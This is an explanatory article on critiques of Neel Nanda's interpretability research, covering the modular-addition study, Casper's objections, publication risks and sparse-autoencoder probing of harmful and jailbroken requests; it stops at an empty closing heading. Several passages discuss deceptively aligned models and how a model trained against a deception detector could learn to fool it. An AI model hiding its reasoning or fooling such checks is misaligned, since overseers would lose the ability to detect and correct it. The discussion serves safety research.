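# Criticisms of Neel Nanda's interpretability research and Nanda's replies

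## Nanda's early research and its case for safety, 2021 to early 2023

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Researchers in this field try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and Nanda hopes this work will make advanced AI safer. Since 2022, other researchers have questioned whether it serves that purpose. Nanda has responded partly by defending the work and partly by changing his aims.

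Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, did several research internships and then joined the AI company Anthropic. There he worked with Chris Olah, who led the then tiny field of interpretability. When Nanda spoke to the podcast AXRP (2023), he was doing independent research and about to join DeepMind. He expected to be an ordinary member of the team there but, as Robert Wiblin recounts, took it over when its lead stepped down.

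Nanda also trains a good share of the people who enter the field, mostly through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. In a 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers. Seven of those researchers had gone on to interpretability work at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the British government's AI Security Institute. He gives applicants a long list of suggested problems and tells them he will be more excited by projects close to his own interests. A change in what he finds promising therefore affects dozens of first papers. He told MIT Technology Review, for its annual list Innovators Under 35 (2025), that he had seen professors complain about too many doctoral applicants wanting to do mechanistic interpretability, and added,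 "I like to think I helped."

### What researchers look for inside a network

A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. When someone feeds the network a sentence, it combines the parameters with the input by simple arithmetic, producing intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who has the network can print out all of its activations, but as Nanda said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, "we just don't know what any of it means".

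A feature is a concept that the network represents in those numbers. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and "this text is a Bible verse". Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations and represented "Python code" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength would be 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. Activations of (3, 4) would give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong sign of Python code, while activations of (4, −3) would give 0.

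A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. A researcher collects a few hundred texts, labels each as Python or not, records the model's activations and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe detects only the property the researcher chose to label.

Sparse autoencoders, which became prominent from 2023, are trained without labels. Researchers wanted them because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, which Cammarata now disputes, was superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations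 as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a children's programming lesson, the result might be 5 parts "Python code" and 2 parts "written for children". A person has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Circuits are pieces of a network that carry out an identifiable step. The best-known example from Nanda's time at Anthropic completes repeated phrases. If a text already contains "Neel Nanda", "Nanda" is a good guess after the next "Neel". The circuit uses two attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. The first head marks each word with the word before it, so "Nanda" carries the mark "preceded by Neel". When "Neel" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the position with that mark and predicts the word there, "Nanda".

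The Anthropic researchers found this circuit in a toy model, a network simple enough to study completely, which had two layers and only attention heads. They then found induction heads in every transformer (the design behind modern language models) they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Nanda later found them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, he called this "one of the best vindications thus far" of studying toy models. It is good evidence that a mechanism can carry over from small networks to large ones, though it concerns only one rather simple mechanism.

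Nanda hoped to use such tools to reverse-engineer whole networks. He compared the task to recovering a program's readable source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he had thought it possible to understand everything important in a model. He had also thought there was a good chance of failing, but that the potential benefit justified trying. By the time of the interview, he had given up hope of full understanding. He named his own study of a network that adds as a particular inspiration.

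### The network that learned trigonometry

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around like hours on a clock, returning to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

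The model soon got every training example right but nearly all the unseen pairs wrong, which means it had memorised the answers. Training continued, and after around 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this late jump from memorising to generalising.

Nanda worked out from the trained network's parameters how it got its answers. The network represents each number as an angle. For a given whole number k, the number a becomes a rotation through the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

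1. The first layer of parameters, the embedding, converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these and combine the products, using the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its partner for the sine. This amounts to making one turn after the other. The wrapping comes free, because 113 steps bring the angle back to where it started.
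3. For every candidate answer c, the output parameters compute cos(w(a+b−c)), again by a standard identity.
4. The network repeats this for several values of k and adds the results. The candidate with the highest total is its answer.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of full turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when c is the right answer. One value of k would therefore be enough in principle, and the reason for adding several is easier to see with a smaller modulus. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. The scores for each candidate c are:

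| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding k = 2 raises the lead to 1.60, and using all three frequencies raises it to 3.50. The right answer is at the peak of every wave, but each frequency ranks the wrong answers differently, so a wrong answer that scores high on one wave scores low on another.

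Using additional frequencies helps far more with 113 candidates. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, nearly tying with the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full circle. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, which rules it out. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but well below zero at k = 52. The main network, which nobody had programmed with any trigonometry, used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

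### Testing the explanation

A wave pattern in the parameters could be a coincidence or a by-product of some other method. Nanda and colleagues therefore relied on ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect on its loss, a score of the network's error.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The researchers first replaced these neurons' outputs with the expressions, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. When they kept only the parts of the expressions that the algorithm needs, the loss fell by 77%.

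Next they deleted frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made performance much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, ran the same algorithm with three or four other key frequencies each. Without its key frequencies, each network did worse than random guessing.

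The improvements are the most persuasive part. Replacing the real mechanism with an explanation that merely resembled it would normally reduce performance, but here the discarded remainder seems to have been noise. The account is incomplete, since 79 neurons did not fit the formulas well and were left unchanged in the first test. The result has held up for the networks Nanda and colleagues trained, but it does not explain every network that can add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats modular addition as fully reverse-engineered and shows that a network trained to multiply converts the problem into addition. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that later researchers found different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

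Knowing the algorithm let them trace how it had developed. They measured how well the network performed at each stage of training with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it performed without them. The network spent the first 1,400 passes memorising. The trigonometric circuit then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy rose suddenly only in the last phase, when weight decay, a training rule that penalises large parameters, removed the memorised answers.

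Nanda and colleagues called this a proof of concept. The analysis had taken a lot of manual work, their measures applied only to small networks on one task, and they could not predict when a jump would occur. The researcher Stephen Casper soon objected to using such toy tasks at all.

### How understanding was supposed to make AI safer

Nanda had set out the wider case in about March 2022, while still at Anthropic, in the blog post *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would make AI safer. Nanda collected 19 that he had heard from others, to clarify his thinking about how interpretability might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He wrote the post in one to three hours and called its contents "pretty scattered and early stage thoughts". Critics later treated it as the field's main justification and directed most of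 their criticism at a few of the theories.

Nanda favoured auditing, in which a company would train a system, examine its internals for signs of bad goals, and release it only if it passed. This is meant to guard against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training and tests while pursuing other goals. Behavioural tests cannot rule this out, because an honest model and a careful deceiver would give the same answers. Nanda separately listed a less demanding version, auditing for deception alone, which might work even if researchers could inspect only random parts of a model. He saw it as a fallback in case interpretability proved harder than he hoped.

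Nanda argued that a deceptive model might fail such an inspection because training corrects a model's outputs but gives it no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. A model could therefore become very good at giving deceptive answers without learning to disguise the computation behind them. He compared this to aliens reading his mind, saying he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their instruments would miss. On AXRP, he added that the value of auditing depends on how much work it takes. He said that being able to check one system with two years of work by many people would be "reasonably useful", but that being able to reach a reasonable verdict within a day would be more useful.

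A second route was to help other safety researchers, who would learn more from their experiments if they could see why a model gave a bad answer. Nanda called this a force multiplier. A small discussion group that scored the list ranked this route first, just ahead of the two kinds of auditing.

Interpretability might also improve predictions about future systems by uncovering principles of how networks work and how they change with size. Nanda's example was the induction head, whose sudden appearance during training shows that a model can gain abilities quickly. The addition network was later a worked example of this idea, but only in hindsight, because the measurements depended on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues had found in the network after training.

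The disagreement Nanda found most interesting within the group was over whether to use the tools during training, for instance by penalising a model whenever they detected deception. Nanda doubted that any tool would keep working if used this way, since training would push the model towards whatever fooled the tool. Others thought training was the best time to use the tools. They reasoned that a model would have to be a clumsy deceiver before it became a skilled one, and that a clumsy deceiver could not fool the tool, so the penalty could steer the model away from deception before it became skilled.

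Nanda did not rely on any single route to justify his own work. He told AXRP that being too goal-directed can be a mistake in basic science, and that he expected much of the research to be useful in ways nobody could foresee. In a later comment on the post, he wrote that it was better to keep many routes in mind than to plan backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

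## Toy models, usefulness and the fear of speeding up AI, 2022 to 2024

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, set out his objections in twelve blog posts, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". He had recently helped to survey more than 300 papers on the internals of neural networks, and he thought most of this research was unproductive. He considered an interpretability tool useful if it helps an engineer find or fix a fault in a model, and thought it should be compared with every other way of doing that. He saw few engineers using these tools on real systems.

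In an early post, Casper told a story about two researchers trying to fix a racially biased image classifier. Its moral was that nobody should choose a difficult, interesting method over an easy one that works as well. Casper suspected mechanistic interpretability researchers of doing this. He listed results that other methods had already achieved and asked readers how impressed they would be to hear that someone had achieved the same by studying circuits.

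The fifth and sixth posts focus on mechanistic interpretability. Casper criticised Chris Olah's work on image models, later work at Anthropic and elsewhere, and the addition study by Nanda and colleagues, but not all for the same reasons.

Casper's complaint about cherry-picking concerned Olah's papers of 2017 and 2020, which showed striking pictures of what selected neurons respond to. The pictures for randomly chosen neurons are usually much murkier. When other researchers asked people to predict a neuron's response, ordinary example images helped them more than the generated pictures. Casper did not make this complaint about the addition study, which he called "thorough to the point of leaving little room for plausible doubt".

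Casper objected to the task, adding numbers modulo 113, because it has no special importance for AI safety. He wanted researchers to explain how they chose such tasks, since someone who tries several and reports only the one that works will look more successful than they are. He also disliked how much expert labour the work took. Above all, he could not find a tool from this line of research that engineers would choose over the alternatives for a practical problem.

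Casper was equally doubtful about the safety case that Nanda had found most promising, inspecting a model for deception. He argued that finding and removing deception is nearly the same technical problem as finding and removing a Trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data and that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Mechanistic interpretability, he said, is not the only way to attempt this. He favoured latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour and teaches the model to behave well anyway. An engineer could use this method without first understanding the circuit responsible for the behaviour.

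### Explaining a network as writing a program

Casper's central argument compares interpretability to programming. To explain a network, a researcher has to guess what procedure it follows and then test the guess. Casper thought the testing might be manageable, but the guessing amounts to writing a program that does what the network does, either from examples of its behaviour or by translating its parameters into something readable. After decades of work, computer scientists had not solved either problem for large programs. Even translation between Python and Java, two languages that people can read, relied on many hand-written rules.

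People can do the guessing themselves if the task is easy enough, such as modular addition, which anyone who knows a little programming can write in one line. But Casper said nobody needs a neural network for that. People use deep learning for tasks they cannot program, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation, and he expected dangerous failures in advanced AI to come from mechanisms of that harder kind. Success on toy tasks would therefore be little evidence that the method could find such failures. He concluded that safety researchers should prioritise only one type of mechanistic work, automating the guesses. In a comment posted as scasper, he blamed the failure to see this connection for "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

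The argument explains well why the early successes were all so simple. But it conflates writing a program for modular addition, which is easy, with finding the program the network uses. The network's program uses cosines, which nobody would include in a one-line version. Nanda had to find them in the parameters, and the tests described earlier show that he found the right ones.

How much of a network one is trying to explain also matters. No one could write a chatbot by hand, but a person may be able to describe some of its parts, such as the induction heads that continue a repeated phrase. Whether such parts account for enough of the dangerous behaviour is an empirical question. Casper's comparison with programming also gives less reason for pessimism now than it did in 2023, because AI models have become good at writing and translating programs. Parameters are still harder to work from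 than source code, because no programmer organised them for a reader.

In May 2023, Casper gave Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, a further reason to doubt that people would understand networks in human terms. In a 2019 experiment, researchers made changes to images that a person would not notice but that caused a network to misclassify, say, a cat as a dog. They labelled each altered image with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these images. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a human, but the new network still did well on unaltered images, so the patterns people couldn't see must have carried real information about cats and dogs. People who look only for familiar concepts would miss these patterns.

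Filan answered that a pattern in mathematics can look random until someone proves a theorem that explains it. Casper agreed that the same might happen with networks if researchers were willing to describe them in unfamiliar terms, as Nanda had when he used waves to describe the addition network.

### The replies

One reader objected that in "a huge number of cases in science" work on toy problems had produced theories that later solved real problems. The reader thought a deep understanding of small mechanisms could prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper did not dispute the history, but replied that understanding toy networks might be an easier kind of problem, in which case it would be like writing simple sorting programs by hand in the hope of learning how to automate programming. He also thought that toy work should eventually lead to competitive tools, and that six years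 of research on circuits had shown no clear trend in that direction.

Another reader thought full automation was too much to ask. Human insight is useful, the reader argued, and human effort needs to grow much more slowly than the network. If a model a thousand times larger takes only twice as long to explain, a person can stay involved. This is a better test of scaling than Casper's, though researchers have seldom measured how many hours their explanations took.

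Casper did not want exploratory research to stop. He told Filan that he had "no argument in theory" against the hope that basic science would lead to safety, but the record gave him doubts, because people had been making similar promises since about 2017. He thought that most interpretability research in AI safety was aimed at basic understanding and wanted a more even mix of basic and practical work, especially if powerful AI might arrive soon. He also thought practical tasks would show whether the field was making progress. He had helped build one such test, which hides Trojans in image models and checks whether interpretability tools help people find them.

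In the seventh post in the sequence, Casper set a more modest challenge. He trained two small networks to label data according to secret rules and invited researchers to recover the rules from them. The networks were still toy models, but this time the researchers explaining them had not chosen the task. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions for both networks within months.

Nanda seems never to have published a point-by-point answer to the sequence. He commented on drafts of the fifth and sixth posts, and Casper thanked him for correcting a mistake about the induction-head research. Nanda's other statements from the time make his general view clear. On AXRP, for example, he remarked that basic science often proves useful in ways nobody foresaw. The first reader had made much the same reply, and Casper's answer applies equally to both. By January 2025 the two men agreed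 on at least part of the diagnosis. Both co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which said that researchers had many problems left to solve before the field could deliver its practical benefits.

### Two tests in larger models

Nanda also co-authored an early test of whether circuit analysis works in a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answered multiple-choice questions with options marked A to D. They examined how Chinchilla produced the right letter once it had identified the correct option, but did not try to explain how it identified that option.

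They first measured how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Then they used activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different answers, copied a component's activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match, as it should if the component carries the answer. This narrowed the search to 45 components, including 32 of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads. Some of these heads attended from the end of the question to the correct letter and copied it.

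The researchers then studied how those heads recognised the right letter. Each head compares positions in the text using vectors of 128 numbers, but the researchers could compress these to three dimensions with almost no loss of performance on ordinary questions. The compressed vectors seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item". To test whether this was the whole explanation, the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, which should have made no difference if only position mattered. With random letters, the explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

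The tools therefore worked in a very large model, which Casper's critique had given reason to doubt, but they gave an incomplete account of a very simple step. That step was looking up the letter beside a given answer, which any programmer could write code to do. Lieberum and colleagues did not study how the model's knowledge of chemistry or law produces the answer, which nobody could program by hand.

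Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, later tested whether one toy-model result carries over to general-purpose language models. They asked GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, each with between six and eight billion parameters, for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got about 80% right, Pythia 77% and Llama 98%.

Inside the models, each number lies on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. One coordinate grows steadily with the number's size, while the others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit. Each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, a full circle plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The other coordinates help determine the rest of the number.

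Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models used the helix by replacing their representation of a number with the one the formula predicted. The models could still add using the replacement. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons accounted for most of the computation, and many of them followed the expected waves. The researchers could not determine exactly how the models combine two helices into a third, and their account fitted Llama less well than GPT-J.

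This is the best evidence that the addition study's results apply beyond one artificial network. The large models had learned from ordinary text, without special training on clock arithmetic, and they still used rotations. Nanda's result also gave later researchers an idea of what to look for, so they did not have to start from nothing. The finding in large models weakens Casper's claim that toy results would not transfer. It does not answer his complaint about usefulness, because calculators are already better at addition and a model's ability to add is not a safety concern.

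### Could the research speed up AI?

Other critics worried that interpretability might help people build more powerful AI, because a researcher who understands why a network works may also see how to improve it. Many people in AI safety think AI is already advancing too fast for safety research to keep up.

In a 2022 essay that was otherwise favourable to interpretability, Hobbhahn wrote that there was some chance Nanda's analysis of grokking would eventually improve AI systems. If researchers understood why accuracy jumps late in training, they might change the training so that the jump came sooner and models learned faster. He still thought Nanda had been right to publish.

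Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least because it was specific to toy models and "pretty far from the state of the art frontier". He thought any effect on AI progress would be indirect, perhaps through a better general science of deep learning, and too hard to predict to guide action. He rated the benefits for safety "minor to moderate" and did not consider this the interpretability research most relevant to preventing a catastrophe.

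Toy work looks harmless because it is far removed from real systems, and the same distance makes it look useless. Nanda could consistently call it both useful and safe if he claimed only a small benefit and a still smaller risk. But anyone who cites the helix in GPT-J to show that toy findings carry over to real models cannot also argue that toy work is safe because it is far removed from them.

The dispute widened in 2023, when Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the addition study, asked several researchers whether to publish mechanistic interpretability findings at all. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They found very few cases in which interpreting a network had led to a more capable one, but this did not reassure them much, because perhaps the research was too far behind the best models to help anybody.

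Lucius Bushnaq, who wanted the field to aim much higher, made the same point more sharply. He thought that aligning an advanced model would require enough understanding to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that people with that knowledge could probably build much stronger AI. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have liked a large community that shared its findings only among its members.

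Nanda opposed secrecy. He wanted a large, thriving field that included academics, and he accepted that some of them would be excited about making AI more capable. He thought choosing good research mattered more than deciding afterwards whether to publish it, because a project that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth starting. He was concerned about findings that directly help people build stronger models, and named induction heads as an example. He thought indirect effects were too hard to trace to justify holding back research. He added that newcomers worried about this far too much and "should chill out", since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

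He also conceded that interpretability had so far done little for either safety or AI progress, "mostly because we aren't very good at it". If it succeeded, he expected it to help both, but to help safety more than most other AI research would. Casper was also fairly relaxed about publication. He pointed out that making a network easier to interpret often makes it perform worse. He added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers had helped to develop, was already changing the world while people were still debating research on circuits.

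One example in the same debate was *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on state space models. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry a running summary through the text, so doubling its length slightly more than doubles the computation. They had been worse at language than attention models. To find out why, the researchers gave them small artificial tasks, including one based on the Anthropic paper on induction heads, which Nanda co-wrote. In that task, when a special symbol appears for the second time, the model has to recall what followed it the first time.

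Existing state space models did badly at this, and Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, that did well. A 125-million-parameter model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted ordinary web text better than a standard transformer of the same size.

Chan thought in 2023 that this should change few minds, since no advance with such a history had contributed to the best models, and most clever architectures stop helping as models grow. But Gu and Dao (2023) built on H3's design in *Mamba*, and again used the induction task, this time to show that their model could recall a symbol across a million steps after training on sequences of 256. In 2025 the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron-H, a family of language models in which Mamba layers replace most of the attention. The Nemotron-H models matched or beat comparable open models and produced text up to three times as fast.

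Interpretability played a small part in this. Work on state space models began before anyone had described an induction head, and researchers might well have exposed the same weakness with another test. Still, the finding gave engineers an easy way to see what their models lacked, and it came from the part of Nanda's early work that had carried over best from toy models to large ones. The grokking study has led to nothing comparable so far, and on that point his reply to Hobbhahn has held up.

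Readers of the H3 discussion disagreed about what to infer from such cases. One argued that the field was probably harmful overall, because improving AI is easier than making it safe and has more people working on it, so those people will get to any new insight first. Another replied that this does not follow, because if engineers already have many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, while a first workable method for a hard safety problem could be very valuable. The second argument seems right, but it depends on interpretability supplying such a method.

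By October 2024 Casper thought mechanistic interpretability was close to being useful, and he wondered whether he should have spent less time on its failures and more on what would happen if it succeeded. He expected the tools to favour safety somewhat, because it should be easier to remove an ability from a model than to add one. But he had little confidence that the leading AI companies would use them only for safety, or that outsiders would be able to tell whether they did.

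In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford professor Christopher Potts responds to people who dismiss interpretability as mere analysis by saying that its best techniques tend to be ones that can improve models. He also urges researchers to work on problems that matter in themselves, instead of toy problems chosen in the hope that others will find a use for the method. Casper had asked for much the same in 2023, but by his later standard, an improvement counts only if it increases safety more than capabilities.

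## Sparse autoencoders: enthusiasm and negative results, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 two teams published promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method that interpretability researchers could apply to ordinary language models instead of toy ones. Much of the field then took up SAEs, including Nanda's group.

In its first progress update, in April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. The same month, the team introduced Gated SAEs. Training normally penalises an SAE for its active features, which keeps their number low but also makes the SAE underestimate their strength, so a feature with a true strength of 5 might come out as 4.5. A Gated SAE uses separate calculations for whether a feature is active and how strong it is. In the team's tests, Gated SAEs used half as many active features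 as ordinary SAEs to reproduce activations about equally well.

That summer the team publicly released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The work took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Nanda's students and outside collaborators also worked on SAEs. ML Anthology's list of Nanda's 2025 papers includes one on Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and fine-grained features together, and one on a way to break down activations using less compute.

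In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's "charisma and sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". Garriga-Alonso admits to not following the excitement at its peak, so this is an impression formed afterwards. The impression fits what Nanda has said about the number of people he trains, but Anthropic drew at least as much public attention to SAEs. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released a version of its chatbot that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because the feature for the bridge had been turned up.

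### Casper's predictions

Casper aimed his best-known criticism of SAEs at Anthropic, not at Nanda. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about what the company would do in its next SAE paper, each with a probability. When the paper appeared on 21 May, he judged that Anthropic had done three of the ten. It had shown convincing-looking examples (which he had put at 99%), made simple edits to the model's behaviour (95%) and given a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task (80%). It had done none of the other seven, which included finding and fixing an unknown fault and detecting unusual inputs. He had put each of those at between 5% and 25%.

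In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper scored the paper against his predictions. For each thing it did, he added 1 minus the probability he had given, and for each thing it did not do, he subtracted the probability. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This equals the three successes he saw minus the 3.74 he expected. Even if the predictions were independent and his probabilities exactly right, the score would typically differ from zero by about one, so it is weak evidence that the paper disappointed. His better point was that Anthropic had not shown SAEs beating other methods at any practical task.

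Casper also wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability research was partly "safety washing", work presented as safety research to win good publicity. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had falsely told governments that researchers had solved the problem of understanding AI models, and Casper thought Anthropic's announcements had contributed to this claim. Readers replied that Anthropic had been open about how much remained to be done and that Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for its own false statement. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought that headlines about interpretable features in large models encouraged the misunderstanding. He did not consider SAE research misguided.

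By October 2024 he was more hopeful. He sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification: researchers assert an explanation without testing it.
2. Basic science: they use the explanation to make a prediction, and the prediction holds.
3. Toy demonstrations: they do a useful type of task, but on an easy or hand-picked example.
4. Useful engineering: they do a useful task in a way that competes with or beats other methods.
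5. Net safety benefit: the tool reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more capable.

Casper put the best recent SAE work high in the third tier. He thought researchers had barely reached the fourth, with a study that extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to strong players.

Nanda had recently opened a prediction market on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year, and it stood at 63%. Casper, a persistent critic of interpretability research, praised the market's rules, guessed that Nanda's team was already working on such a task, and thought the probability should be higher.

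Casper also made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the probabilities added up to far too much. They implied an average of 1.65 successes in a single paper. Shah wrote that a team with a good result on any one item would probably publish that result alone, and that the next paper might equally be about basic science or a negative result. He advised predicting what would happen by a certain date, since the contents of "the next paper" depend on how a team happens to divide its work. Casper replied that an average of 1.65 did not seem too crazy to him, but he agreed that Shah had a good point and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did a single thing really well.

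The first promising application to a real problem came within two months. A company was using a language model to write software tests and wanted it to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for matching text. Researchers suppressed SAE features that were active when the model wrote such expressions. With little labelled data, this worked better than the baselines they tried. But the company had not adopted the method, and Arthur Conmy of Nanda's team asked why it could not simply check the output for regular expressions, go back a little whenever one appeared, and insert a comment telling the model not to use them.

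### The harmful-intent test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, including Nanda, published their own test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, even those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training.

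The group used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20. They had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test, which used different collections of prompts and different jailbreaks. In training, for instance, some harmful requests came with an instruction to play a role in a television show. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request (in training) or to repeat one in capital letters (in the test).

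They compared linear probes on these activations with two kinds of SAE probe. One used only the SAE feature that best separated harmful from harmless requests, and the other combined 2 to 50 features.

The group expected linear probes to do at least as well as SAE probes on familiar data, because linear probes learn directly from the labels. They hoped SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can pick up any accidental pattern in the training examples, such as the wording of a particular jailbreak, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful features might use only those for "danger" and "violence".

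The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on out-of-distribution data. Probes using a single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap. With about 20, the SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were still worse than the linear probes on the out-of-distribution test.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on too little of the model's own conversation, so they trained them further on chats. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It did worse on unfamiliar data than a probe on the original activations, so the SAE must have lost some of the relevant information, and picking the wrong features can't be the whole explanation.

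The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, and all the harmful examples were instructions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison. The corrections also helped the linear probes, so the comparison understated the SAEs' contribution.

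One reader thought the test unfair because it started from a human definition of harm. An SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept, which would help more with understanding the model but less with matching people's labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse. That would better test whether SAEs reveal how a model works internally. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs a classifier that matches its own definition of harm, and the method that needed less compute did better at that task.

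The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone fixed the main defects.

### A broader comparison

Nanda also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested SAE probes much more widely. The researchers collected 113 classification datasets and made the task hard in four ways: few training examples, two classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data.

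SAE probes did best on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many datasets a few wins would occur by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They found no consistent improvement.

The project had begun as a two-week sprint in Nanda's MATS stream, and its first write-up answered the question of what SAE probing was good for with "Absolutely something!" After further work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called the results "substantially more negative", mostly because of better baselines. SAEs had seemed better at picking up evidence scattered through a text, because a researcher can take each feature's highest value anywhere in it. Anthropic had found a slight benefit from this when detecting requests related to biological weapons. But most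 of the advantage disappeared when SAEs were compared with a probe that learned which words to attend to. Simpler methods also found the dataset flaws that SAEs had exposed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that the earlier positive studies each examined a single example, and that their baselines varied in quality. The reversal within Nanda's own stream shows how easily such evidence can mislead.

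### What the failures were evidence of

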